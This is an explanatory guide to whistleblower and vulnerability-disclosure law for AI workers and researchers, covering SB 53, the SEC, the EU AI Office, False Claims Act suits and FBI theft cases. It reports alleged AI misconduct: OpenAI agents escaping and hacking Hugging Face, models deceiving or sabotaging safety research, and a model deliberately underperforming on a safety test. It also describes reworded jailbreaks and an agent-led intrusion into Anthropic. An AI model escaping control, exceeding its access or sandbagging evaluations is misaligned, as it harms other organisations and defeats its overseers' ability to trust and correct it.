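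Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and keep the reporter's identity confidential. An employee can use that channel or report directly to a public authority. The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, accepts anonymous reports through an online tool.

The directive protects her for going public in three situations:

- She has reported the breach to an authority, and it has taken no appropriate action within the directive's time limits.
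- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

An engineer in Paris could use the rule on irreversible damage to warn the public that a developer's model weights are easy to steal, because the developer could never recall a stolen copy. But the directive protects her from liability only if she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. For example, she could tell a newspaper that former employees still have access to the weights, but she would have no good reason to disclose the password.

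The EU whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically breaking them. It has no general category for dangers that involve no such breach. Because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, an engineer in San Francisco probably can't use it against her American employer, even if the model is sold in Paris.

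### Researchers who do not work for the company

None of these laws helps an independent researcher working at home who finds a flaw in an AI company's product. Her main protection comes from following the customs of coordinated vulnerability disclosure and from promises that companies and prosecutors have made.

Under the customs of coordinated disclosure, an outside researcher reports a flaw to the company privately and delays publication for an agreed time, often about 90 days. If the company ignores her, she may publish anyway, which gives it a reason to answer. She can therefore publicly disclose a flaw that an employee could safely report only to a supervisor or an official.

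The disclosure process works less well for AI models than for ordinary software. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, so a researcher may have to warn several companies. Those companies may not have a real fix, because after they block the exact wording the researcher used, a slightly different version may work just as well.

A security researcher's greatest legal risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research. The research must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, and the researcher must try to avoid harming anyone. She must also use what she learns primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands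 money to keep quiet does not qualify.

The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. It usually also states that the company authorizes the research, so a researcher with that permission has not accessed the system without authorization.

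Safe harbors written for ordinary software don't always cover research on a model's behavior. Someone who tries to make a model give dangerous answers may break the company's terms of use, and the company can close their account without going to court. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs vulnerability programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI testing. It protects only people testing the systems of companies that adopt it.

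None of the ten state bills on frontier AI examined in Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) contains a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith research that uses a frontier model. The bills come from seven states, and four of the bills are now law. None makes researchers liable for anything. Disclose.io, which promotes safe harbors, focused mainly on researchers who use a model to test someone else's system with the owner's permission.

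These bills could affect such researchers indirectly. They require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, and a cautious developer may respond by making its model refuse more requests that look like hacking. The model might then refuse to help a researcher whom a company has asked to test its defenses. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were already refusing such requests, so the bills may have changed little.

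Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond what the owner authorized, so a permitted test is not an attack. Disclose.io points out that this is only a definition. It removes permitted tests from the risks a developer must plan for, but the developer can still treat them as misuse.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral disagreed over whether Cathedral had followed the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. Cathedral was founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a defunct federal cost-cutting office. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarizes a draft of Cathedral's report that the Washington Post had seen.

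According to the draft, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Cathedral presented this as a warning to every American company that ordinary office software could expose even the most advanced organizations. It said it had followed best practices for security research and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

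Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models, and had earlier spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting.

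Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His review supports Cathedral's finding but does not show that Cathedral followed the rules. The two companies' accounts could both be partly true, since a researcher can copy very little data and still leave some of her actions out of her report.

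Cathedral and Anthropic each had a reason to favor their own version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the government, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic was weeks from selling its shares to the public. A commercial motive does not disqualify research under the Justice Department's policy, which requires only that the researcher use the findings primarily to improve security.

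The omissions Anthropic alleges would matter more. A safe harbor normally applies only to researchers who follow the program's rules, so a company that believes someone broke them may also believe it is free to sue. Cathedral's route through other companies' software is also a problem, because Anthropic can permit researchers to test its own systems but normally can't permit them to break into a supplier's.

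## How do regulators evaluate a report?

A regulator has to decide whether it has authority over the problem and whether the report contains facts that its staff can check. It usually doesn't pursue a report that fails on either point, however serious the danger.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives more detail about how it sorts tips than the other agencies an AI worker is likely to contact do. California has published little about how it judges reports on AI, so an engineer there has to infer most of the criteria from SB 53 and the SEC's practice.

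Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco has published a framework under SB 53. In it, the company promises that everyone with access to unreleased model weights has an individual account and that a second person approves every copy. An engineer finds that eighty employees can copy the next model's weights through one shared account without approval, and she decides to report this to the state.

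### How the SEC sorts tips

Since 2010 the SEC has been able to pay people 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. Because people argue over who deserves an award, the SEC has had to define what makes a tip useful. The test in its rules is whether the information was "sufficiently specific, credible, and timely" to make the staff open an investigation, reopen one, or look into new conduct as part of an existing one.

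That test determines who can be paid, not which tips the staff must read, but it is the best published guide to which tips they act on. The rules don't define its three adjectives, but the SEC's whistleblower office has explained them through examples over the years. Good tips name the people involved, point to particular documents or transactions, and concern recent or ongoing conduct.

Tipsters fill out a form describing what happened, how they know, and what documents support their account. Anyone who wants an award must declare under penalty of perjury that their answers are true. Tipsters can stay anonymous, but they need a lawyer to claim an award anonymously. Staff in the Enforcement Division read the tips and send the promising ones to investigators. If a team is already investigating the company, the tip usually goes to that team.

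In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the SEC received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips, including more than 14,000 from two people. An engineer's report has to compete with all the others. The SEC awarded $255 million to 47 people that year, compared with nearly $600 million to 68 people the year before, when a single award came to $279 million. Dividing awards by tips wouldn't give a success rate, because most awards are for tips from earlier years and a tip can lead to a case too small for an award.

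SB 53 offers no award, and nobody in California has to rank reporters this way. The table applies the SEC's criteria and the text of SB 53 to the engineer's report. "Published" means a law or an agency sets out the criterion, and "inferred" means it is a reasonable guess from the law or the SEC's practice.

| Step | What strengthens her report | What sinks or delays it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
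| Intake | She uses the Attorney General's hotline | She uses a form meant for something else | Published |
| Jurisdiction | She quotes the promise that the shared account breaks | She describes only "bad security" | Published |
| Specificity | She names the account, the model and the dates | She makes general accusations | Published by the SEC, inferred for California |
| First-hand knowledge | She separates what she saw from what she heard | She presents a rumor as fact | Inferred |
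| Corroboration | She explains where the access list and logs are | Nobody else could check her account | Published by the SEC, inferred for California |
| Urgency | She gives the date when the logs will be deleted | The company fixed the problem long ago | Published by the SEC, inferred for California |
| Referral | She puts sensitive technical details in a separate attachment | No agency has power over the problem | Officials' duty to weigh secrets is published; the value of an attachment is inferred |
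| Investigation | The company's records match her account | The records show that the account could not reach the weights | Inferred |
| Outcome | The breach is severe | The breach is trivial | Published, because severity determines the penalty |

### Finding the right office

California has at least three places where someone might try to file the engineer's report, and two of them are wrong for it.

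The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) now has a secure online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. In January 2026, the lawyers Gray and Noveroske noted in a guide for companies that the office had not yet released its official system and was giving out contact details in the meantime.

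The engineer doesn't have an incident to report. California law requires the office's system to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" about it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. She would have trouble giving the reasons, because nobody has stolen the weights or been hurt.

The state's Department of Technology also has a form named after the law, but it collects opinions about how the law should define terms such as "frontier developer." The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* tells people not to put confidential information on the form, so it would be the wrong place for details of a live security flaw. It sends people to the Cybersecurity Integration Center to report incidents.

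Her report should go to the Attorney General, the only official who can seek a penalty when a company breaks its framework. By law, the Attorney General's hotline refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. For a breach of SB 53, that authority is probably another part of the Attorney General's office.

A mistake at this stage would probably delay her without removing her legal protection, since section 1102.5 covers reports of violations to either office. But if the staff of the Office of Emergency Services treat her as a member of the public, they can choose whether to review her report, whereas they must review what developers send.

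### Does the agency have power over the problem?

The engineer should quote the promise about individual accounts and say where in the framework it appears, because SB 53 prohibits violating the framework but not bad security in itself.

A report is also stronger if it shows that the law applies to the company, for example by stating that a training run used more than 10^26 operations. A company that published its framework "to comply with SB 53" will have trouble arguing that the law does not cover it.

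SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it. If the shared account existed only on a system built to a federal agency's specifications, the company might claim the contract exception. It would still have to show an actual conflict, and few contracts are likely to require eighty people to share an account.

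A federal agency would need a different version of the report. The SEC would want to know whether the company had misled investors about who could access the model's weights, and the Federal Trade Commission would want to know whether it had misled consumers about the same thing. The engineer can send the same facts to several agencies, as long as she tells each one why they concern it.

A report that describes a danger but no violation of law can fail at this stage, even if it is accurate. LawAI observes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI, and that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law. SB 53 may protect a covered employee who warns about such a risk, but it doesn't prescribe any particular response from the official who receives the warning.

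### Giving investigators something to check

The engineer wrote in a first draft, "Security here is a disaster, and the company is lying about it." Even an official who believed this would not know what to ask the company.

Her second draft reads: "The framework promises individual accounts for anyone who can access unreleased weights. Since at least September 14, about eighty people have been able to copy the next model's weights through one shared account. I saw this on the permissions page on November 2. A colleague told me that a manager approved it to save time, but I have not seen the approval." She names the account but leaves out the password.

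The new draft lists a few documents for an investigator to request, starting with the permissions page and its history. It also separates the colleague's story from what she saw herself, so the rest of the report is still usable if the story about the manager turns out to be wrong.

A whistleblower doesn't need to have seen everything herself. The SEC's rules accept "independent knowledge" gained through conversations at work, so she can earn an award for passing on what a colleague said. First-hand knowledge probably makes a report more credible, because an official can ask a witness follow-up questions that someone repeating her account can't answer. This is an inference, since neither the SEC nor California says how much less weight it gives a second-hand account.

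The SEC limits awards for some people who learn of a problem through their role. Compliance staff and internal auditors usually have to wait 120 days after reporting internally before they can qualify for an award, unless waiting could lead to substantial harm to investors or the company is obstructing an investigation. An engineer whose main job is auditing access controls might fall into this group. The limit affects only the award, and the SEC will still read her tip.

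Her best corroboration may be a description of where to find the evidence, such as the name of the log, the team that keeps it and the number of the internal ticket about the shared account. This may be more useful than a folder of copied files, because an investigator can obtain the originals and show that nobody has altered them. Copying the weights to prove that she could would create the leak she is warning about and make her the obvious suspect.

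Some evidence also identifies the person who supplied it. If only three people have opened the permissions page since September, a screenshot of it narrows the search to them. The SEC's form asks tipsters to point out documents that could reveal who they are, and the engineer could do the same in a letter to California.

California may already have a summary from the company to compare with her report. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. If a recent summary described strict controls on the weights, the conflict with her account would be a reason to look closer. But the office may only let staff with a specific need to know see these summaries. The clause in SB 53 that lets officials share reports with each other doesn't mention the summaries, so the Attorney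 General's investigators might have to ask the company for the information.

### From urgency to an outcome

SB 53 sets deadlines for companies to report incidents, but none for the state to act on an employee's report, so the engineer has to explain why hers can't wait. She could say that the company deletes its access logs after ninety days, and that the first entries will disappear in mid-December. An official can act on that immediately by telling the company to preserve them. This is a better reason than "Anyone could steal the model at any moment", which has been true every day since September.

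The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may then send reports from covered employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first weigh the risks to secrets and security. This makes a report harder to share if sensitive details appear throughout it, so putting them in a separate attachment could help.

If the office investigates, it can demand documents, because California law lets the heads of state departments issue subpoenas. The Attorney General has used subpoenas against OpenAI. An obvious request would be the unredacted text of the framework. The company might answer that the shared account couldn't reach the weights, or that the framework allows exceptions that a committee approves. If the redacted part does allow such exceptions, the engineer was wrong about the violation, though her belief may still have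 been reasonable.

The investigation can end with no further action by the state, for example after the company closes the account, or it can end in a settlement or a lawsuit. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so lawyers could argue over whether eighty people using one account for three months is one violation or many.

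The engineer may never learn which of these happened. SB 53 requires a company to update people who use its internal channel, but it doesn't require the state to update her. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, even from the people whose tips started them. She therefore can't tell from a regulator's silence whether anyone has read her report or is investigating it.

### What California will publish

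The public will not learn much about individual reports. SB 53 exempts both incident reports and reports from covered employees from the state's public records law. The law says that officials "may" pass incident reports on to the Legislature and the Governor, but does not require it. CalMatters (2025) therefore slightly overstated what lawmakers can expect when it reported that they would receive the contents of these reports, possibly with redactions for what companies call trade secrets.

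Lawmakers are guaranteed only anonymized, aggregated summaries. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General's office has reviewed. Both must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

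The agencies may publish little more than totals in these reports to avoid identifying companies. Only a few companies train models large enough to fall under SB 53, so even a sentence such as "one developer lost control of an agent during testing" could identify the company to anyone who follows the news.

The totals will also be incomplete. The Attorney General's report must cover reports from covered employees, which leaves out a report about the same shared account from an accountant who used section 1102.5. It covers only reports that the office has reviewed, so it need not show how many remain unreviewed.

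SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own. The federal rule wouldn't have to require any report to California. No general federal reporting system exists yet, according to Merken and Scarcella. If Congress created one, the state could save companies from reporting twice, but it might then not learn of the incidents.

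### The EU's AI Office

An engineer in Paris who found the same shared account could report it to the EU's AI Office through an online tool that opened in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and gives the reporter a secure inbox, where officials can ask her questions without knowing who she is. Anonymous reports often fail without this kind of contact, because an official who can't ask which account she means may have to drop the report.

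The EU Whistleblower Directive requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the whistleblower asks them not to or an acknowledgment would put her identity at risk. They must tell her within three months, or six if the delay is justified, what they have done or plan to do and why. They may close a case if the breach is clearly minor, and deal with serious breaches first when they have too many reports.

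The deadlines bind the authorities of the member states. The directive also protects people who report to the AI Office, but it does not clearly hold the Office to the same deadlines, because the Office is part of the European Commission. This is awkward for AI workers, since the Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models. If an engineer reports to a national authority to get a guaranteed reply, that authority may have to forward her report to the Commission.

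The AI Office can establish jurisdiction more easily than California can because the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity. The engineer wouldn't need to find a promise that the developer broke. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it treats tips.

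### Do the California offices have the expertise and the power?

LawAI argues that both California offices need access to specialized expertise to evaluate reports about AI, and should work closely together. The engineer's report requires little of that expertise, since anyone who has managed a computer network can understand why eighty people shouldn't share an account. A report that a model had deliberately done badly on a safety test would be much harder to assess, because an official would need to know how the company built the test and what it looks like when a model fails from lack of ability.

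The Office of Emergency Services runs its AI portal through the state's cybersecurity center, which suits reports of stolen weights. The same staff would find it harder to evaluate a report that a model had corrected a novice's mistakes in making a toxin, and would probably need help from biologists. A small group of outside experts whom each office could call at short notice would be an inexpensive improvement, provided that the experts had no financial ties to the developers.

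LawAI's other concern is that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear authority to make a company change its behavior. The reporting requirements make this worse, because an incident report doesn't have to include the cause of the incident or what the company has done to prevent another. A company that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to, so it could file a few accurate sentences on time and never add to them.

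The Attorney General has more power, but SB 53 ties it mainly to violations. Since LawAI wrote its analysis in early 2026, the Attorney General has sued OpenAI under older laws unrelated to frontier frameworks. The lawsuit suggests that the office is less limited than LawAI feared, at least after a serious incident.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Like the engineer, the group alleged that a company had broken its own published framework.

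*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

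OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had not found this ability in the model. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

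The allegation was specific and timely by the SEC's standards, because it concerned a named model released days earlier and a published commitment. Jurisdiction was not a problem. However, the Midas Project had only public documents, and much of the disagreement depended on what had happened inside OpenAI. The company acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Outsiders could point out that an earlier, weaker model had already topped public rankings for autonomous work, but they couldn't see how convincing OpenAI's staff had found the tests.

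An employee could have filled that gap by reporting internal messages she had seen. A message from before the release saying that the safeguards were required but not ready would have undermined OpenAI's later explanation. A message showing that the safety team had always interpreted the framework as OpenAI later did would have been just as useful to an investigator, and would have spared the state a long case.

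SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements, not failures to comply with a framework. If a court read OpenAI's framework as the Midas Project does, OpenAI would have breached it even if everyone there had honestly read it differently. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires companies to pick a safety plan, be honest about it and change it openly if they need to.

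The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 never requires the office to say whether it looked into the allegation. The state sued OpenAI nine months later, but the caption of the complaint did not cite SB 53.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In that case OpenAI itself announced the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, 2026, so the office didn't need a tip to learn about it. Attorney General Rob Bonta started investigating after the attack, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). By early September, he was saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a Politico story.

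According to the newsletter, Bonta had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared the company's restructuring. OpenAI reportedly accepted security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If so, an OpenAI employee who knew that the committee had skipped a review could report this nonpublic information to Bonta's office, which would already have a legitimate interest in it because of the agreement.

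California sued on November 16, less than four months after the announcement, which is quick for a case of this kind. The state relied on subpoenas as well as public information. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI refused to provide details of every incident it knew of. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

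OpenAI disputes that it hides things. According to Boone, its spokesperson pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, and said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. Both accounts could be partly accurate, since a company can publish a lot about one incident and very little about others. No court has ruled on the allegations.

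Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. That would go further than an SB 53 penalty, which is only a fine. It would also address part of LawAI's concern about power, because a public nuisance claim doesn't require the company to have broken a promise. But the state brought the claim after agents had attacked another company, and it is much less certain that it would have sued over an engineer's warning in June.

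The introduction to the complaint doesn't credit any whistleblower. Its account of the incidents relies on OpenAI's admissions and on what outside parties discovered, and it notes that OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control, but their warning is about the technology in general and isn't evidence about a particular test.

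An insider may still have helped. The office would have good reason to keep a source out of a public document, and an insider could have told investigators what to ask without being mentioned in the answers.

Insiders could add a lot to the state's case. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, and employees are often the best witnesses to what managers knew. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. An employee could tell investigators who noticed those signs and which managers heard about them. If OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas were as incomplete as the state says, an employee could still help investigators by naming the missing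 incident reports.

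## How do prosecutors and legislators handle a report?

A prosecutor wants to know whether the report could support a case in court. A legislator wants to know whether it reveals a problem that the public should hear about or that a new law could fix. A regulator mainly wants to know whether a company is following the rules it enforces. The same report can therefore succeed with one recipient and fail with another.

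| Recipient | Purpose | Standard of proof | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Make companies follow its rules | Usually "more likely than not", if a case is contested | Investigations are usually confidential |
| Justice Department, civil case | Recover public money | More likely than not | The complaint is sealed at first and later becomes public |
| Justice Department, criminal case | Punish a crime | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Grand jury proceedings are secret and trials are public |
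| Legislative committee | Oversee agencies and write laws | None | The committee decides what to publish |

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government, in what is called a *qui tam* suit. An engineer could bring one if their company certified that everyone with access to its model weights had a separate account when twelve people were sharing a password.

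She would need a lawyer, because courts generally don't let people bring these suits without one. The lawyer files a complaint in federal court and gives the government a copy. The statute, which govinfo reproduces, also requires her to give the government a written disclosure of "substantially all material evidence and information" she has, so the government starts with much more information than most tips provide.

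The court seals the complaint for at least 60 days, and the company doesn't receive it until the court orders it. While the complaint is sealed, government lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses. They routinely get extensions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Issues Guidance to Expedite FCA Investigations Involving Benefits Fraud*, and the seal can last for years. In May 2026 the Justice Department told its lawyers to finish reviewing suits about benefits fraud within 120 days, as the law firm Tucker Ellis explains, but that limit doesn't apply to a suit about AI security.

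The government can then take over the case, let the engineer pursue it alone, or ask the court to dismiss it. She usually receives 15 to 25 percent of any recovery if the government takes over, and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. Her name normally becomes public when the court lifts the seal.

Dismissal is becoming a greater risk. Paul Perkins, who helped revise the Justice Department's guidelines before he left in 2026, expects the department to use its power to dismiss cases "more aggressively", according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). The revised guidelines also give companies an opening to ask for dismissal. Perkins now works for a law firm that represents companies in these cases, so he has some interest in saying such requests will succeed.

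The department also has many more suits to read, as private parties filed a record 1,297 in fiscal year 2025, up from 980 the year before. According to Law360's *With Data and AI, Whistleblowers Set Off an FCA Tidal Wave*, nearly half of those filed since 2024 came from data miners, outsiders who search public records for signs of fraud. A suit from an engineer who saw the shared password herself should stand out from theirs.

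Some judges doubt that the Constitution allows private people to sue in the government's name. A Florida judge ruled that it doesn't, but a federal appeals court reversed her on September 1, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that other challenges are pending and predicts that the question will reach the Supreme Court.

### Poor security is not enough

To win, the engineer has to prove that the company knowingly made a false claim or statement and that the falsehood mattered to the payment.

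The certification about separate accounts is the false statement, so she doesn't need to show that anyone stole anything. Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official in charge of these cases, has said they are "not about data breaches" and are "premised on misrepresentations", as ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* reports.

Knowledge includes recklessness and deliberate ignorance. An email she sent the compliance department about the shared password a week before it signed the certification would be excellent evidence of knowledge. If the company had promised only "appropriate access controls", it might argue that a reasonable person could think a shared password was appropriate. The Supreme Court limited that defense in 2023, when it held that knowledge depends on what the company itself believed at the time. A manager's message admitting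 that the password broke the contract could therefore defeat the argument.

The last element, materiality, is often the hardest to prove. The U.S. Code (2010) defines a material statement as one "having a natural tendency to influence, or be capable of influencing" a payment. The Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" in 2016 and said minor contract breaches don't meet it. The company would therefore be better off if it had told the agency about the shared password.

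Partial disclosure may not protect a company, though. Brian Markus, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued the company for misrepresenting its compliance with security requirements. Aerojet had told agencies that it didn't fully comply, but Markus said it had hidden the extent of its noncompliance, and in 2019 a judge let that part of the case continue. Markus litigated without the government until Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022. His share was $2.61 million, or about 29 percent, according to National Law Review's *Rocket Fuel for Cyber-Fraud Initiative* (2022).

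### What companies have paid

Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that for more than seven years the company sold agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities, and falsely said the software met recognized standards. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, received $1.9 million, about 19 percent of the settlement.

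This case is probably the closest precedent for a company that sells an AI model to the government, because the alleged weakness was in the product. If a developer falsely told an agency that it had tested its AI assistant against prompt injection, an employee might bring a similar case.

The Georgia Tech case concerned a contractor's own computers. The government alleged that a university lab doing sensitive cyber-defense research failed to install, update or run anti-virus software until December 2021. It also alleged that Georgia Tech gave the Pentagon a security score of 98 out of 110 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team sued in 2022, the government joined in August 2024, and the university's research corporation settled for $875,000 in September 2025. The two former team members shared $201,250, or 23 percent of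 the settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

The Health Care Compliance Association reports in *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) that the sum was much less than observers had expected. A case doesn't require a data breach, but the law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025) that the absence of one may have lowered the sum here.

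In November 2026 the defense contractor ILC agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that it had stored sensitive data in the cloud without proper safeguards and lacked required security plans. Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* that Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, will receive $2.35 million, about 18 percent of the settlement. ILC's parent company said it had inherited the problem when it bought ILC in June 2024 and had fixed it by that October.

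None of these settlements is a finding that the company broke the law. The Justice Department says so about Illumina and Georgia Tech, and ILC's parent company settled without admitting liability. A company may settle even when the case against it is weak, because if it lost, it could owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The government may accept less than it thinks it is owed because it could also lose the case.

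The people who brought these four cases had all worked in cybersecurity or managed products. People in those roles are more likely than a typical engineer to see both the weakness and what the company has told the government about it.

Cybersecurity is still a small part of False Claims Act enforcement. According to McLean's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory*, Jenny counted $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in a year. That is less than one percent of the $6.8 billion in total settlements and judgments that Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports for fiscal year 2025.

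No False Claims Act settlement has yet concerned an AI developer's security. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (November 2026) raised the question of whether a contractor had exaggerated its ability to predict world events, but that concerns how well a product works, and it isn't known to be a False Claims Act case. More cases are likely as the government buys more AI. According to Fina and Suzor's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025), the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

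A sealed lawsuit is a poor way to deal with an urgent danger. ILC had already been complying for two years when it settled, and Georgia Tech's lab already had anti-virus software before anyone sued. If a thief could use the shared password tomorrow, the engineer also needs to tell someone who can change it. The seal covers the lawsuit, so it generally doesn't stop her from discussing the password, but she should ask her lawyer first.

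### How a theft reaches the FBI

The FBI investigates thefts of AI technology, usually under the Economic Espionage Act. The act makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, with a longer maximum sentence if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The company is the victim in such a case and is often the first to contact the FBI. An employee can also report a theft to an FBI field office or through the bureau's online tip form.

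The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows how quickly a case can move once the company has evidence. According to the indictment, Ding began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in 2022. He pasted the material into a notes program on his laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

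Google noticed an upload in early December 2023, but Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work. Late that month the company learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then found the earlier uploads in his network history, and security footage exposed the badge trick. FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

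If the FBI had received the tip a week later, Ding might already have left the country with his devices. Early reports also help preserve records, because investigators can tell a cloud provider to keep an account's data for 90 days while they seek a court order.

Specific evidence matters because each stage of a case requires more of it. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, an allegation is enough for a preliminary investigation, but a full one needs an "articulable factual basis". A search warrant needs probable cause, and a conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A report that "on Sunday at 3 a.m. the shared account copied the weights to a server we don't own" gives investigators a time, an account and a server to look into, whereas "someone could steal our weights" warns of a security risk without describing a crime.

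The shared password would make that case harder. The log would identify the account but not which of its many users was responsible, so agents would have to compare it with badge records, laptops and phones. The law also protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a thief's lawyer could argue that a company with a shared password hadn't taken them. Ding's lawyer made a similar argument about files that thousands of Google employees could open, but the jury convicted him.

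An engineer's complaints about security may therefore help the defense when she reports a theft. She should still include them, because prosecutors must give the defense evidence that favors it, and they would rather learn about a weakness in their case before the trial.

It is a federal crime to retaliate against someone, including by interfering with their job, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. Prosecutors rarely bring these charges and employees can't, so a fired engineer would normally rely on a law such as section 1102.5.

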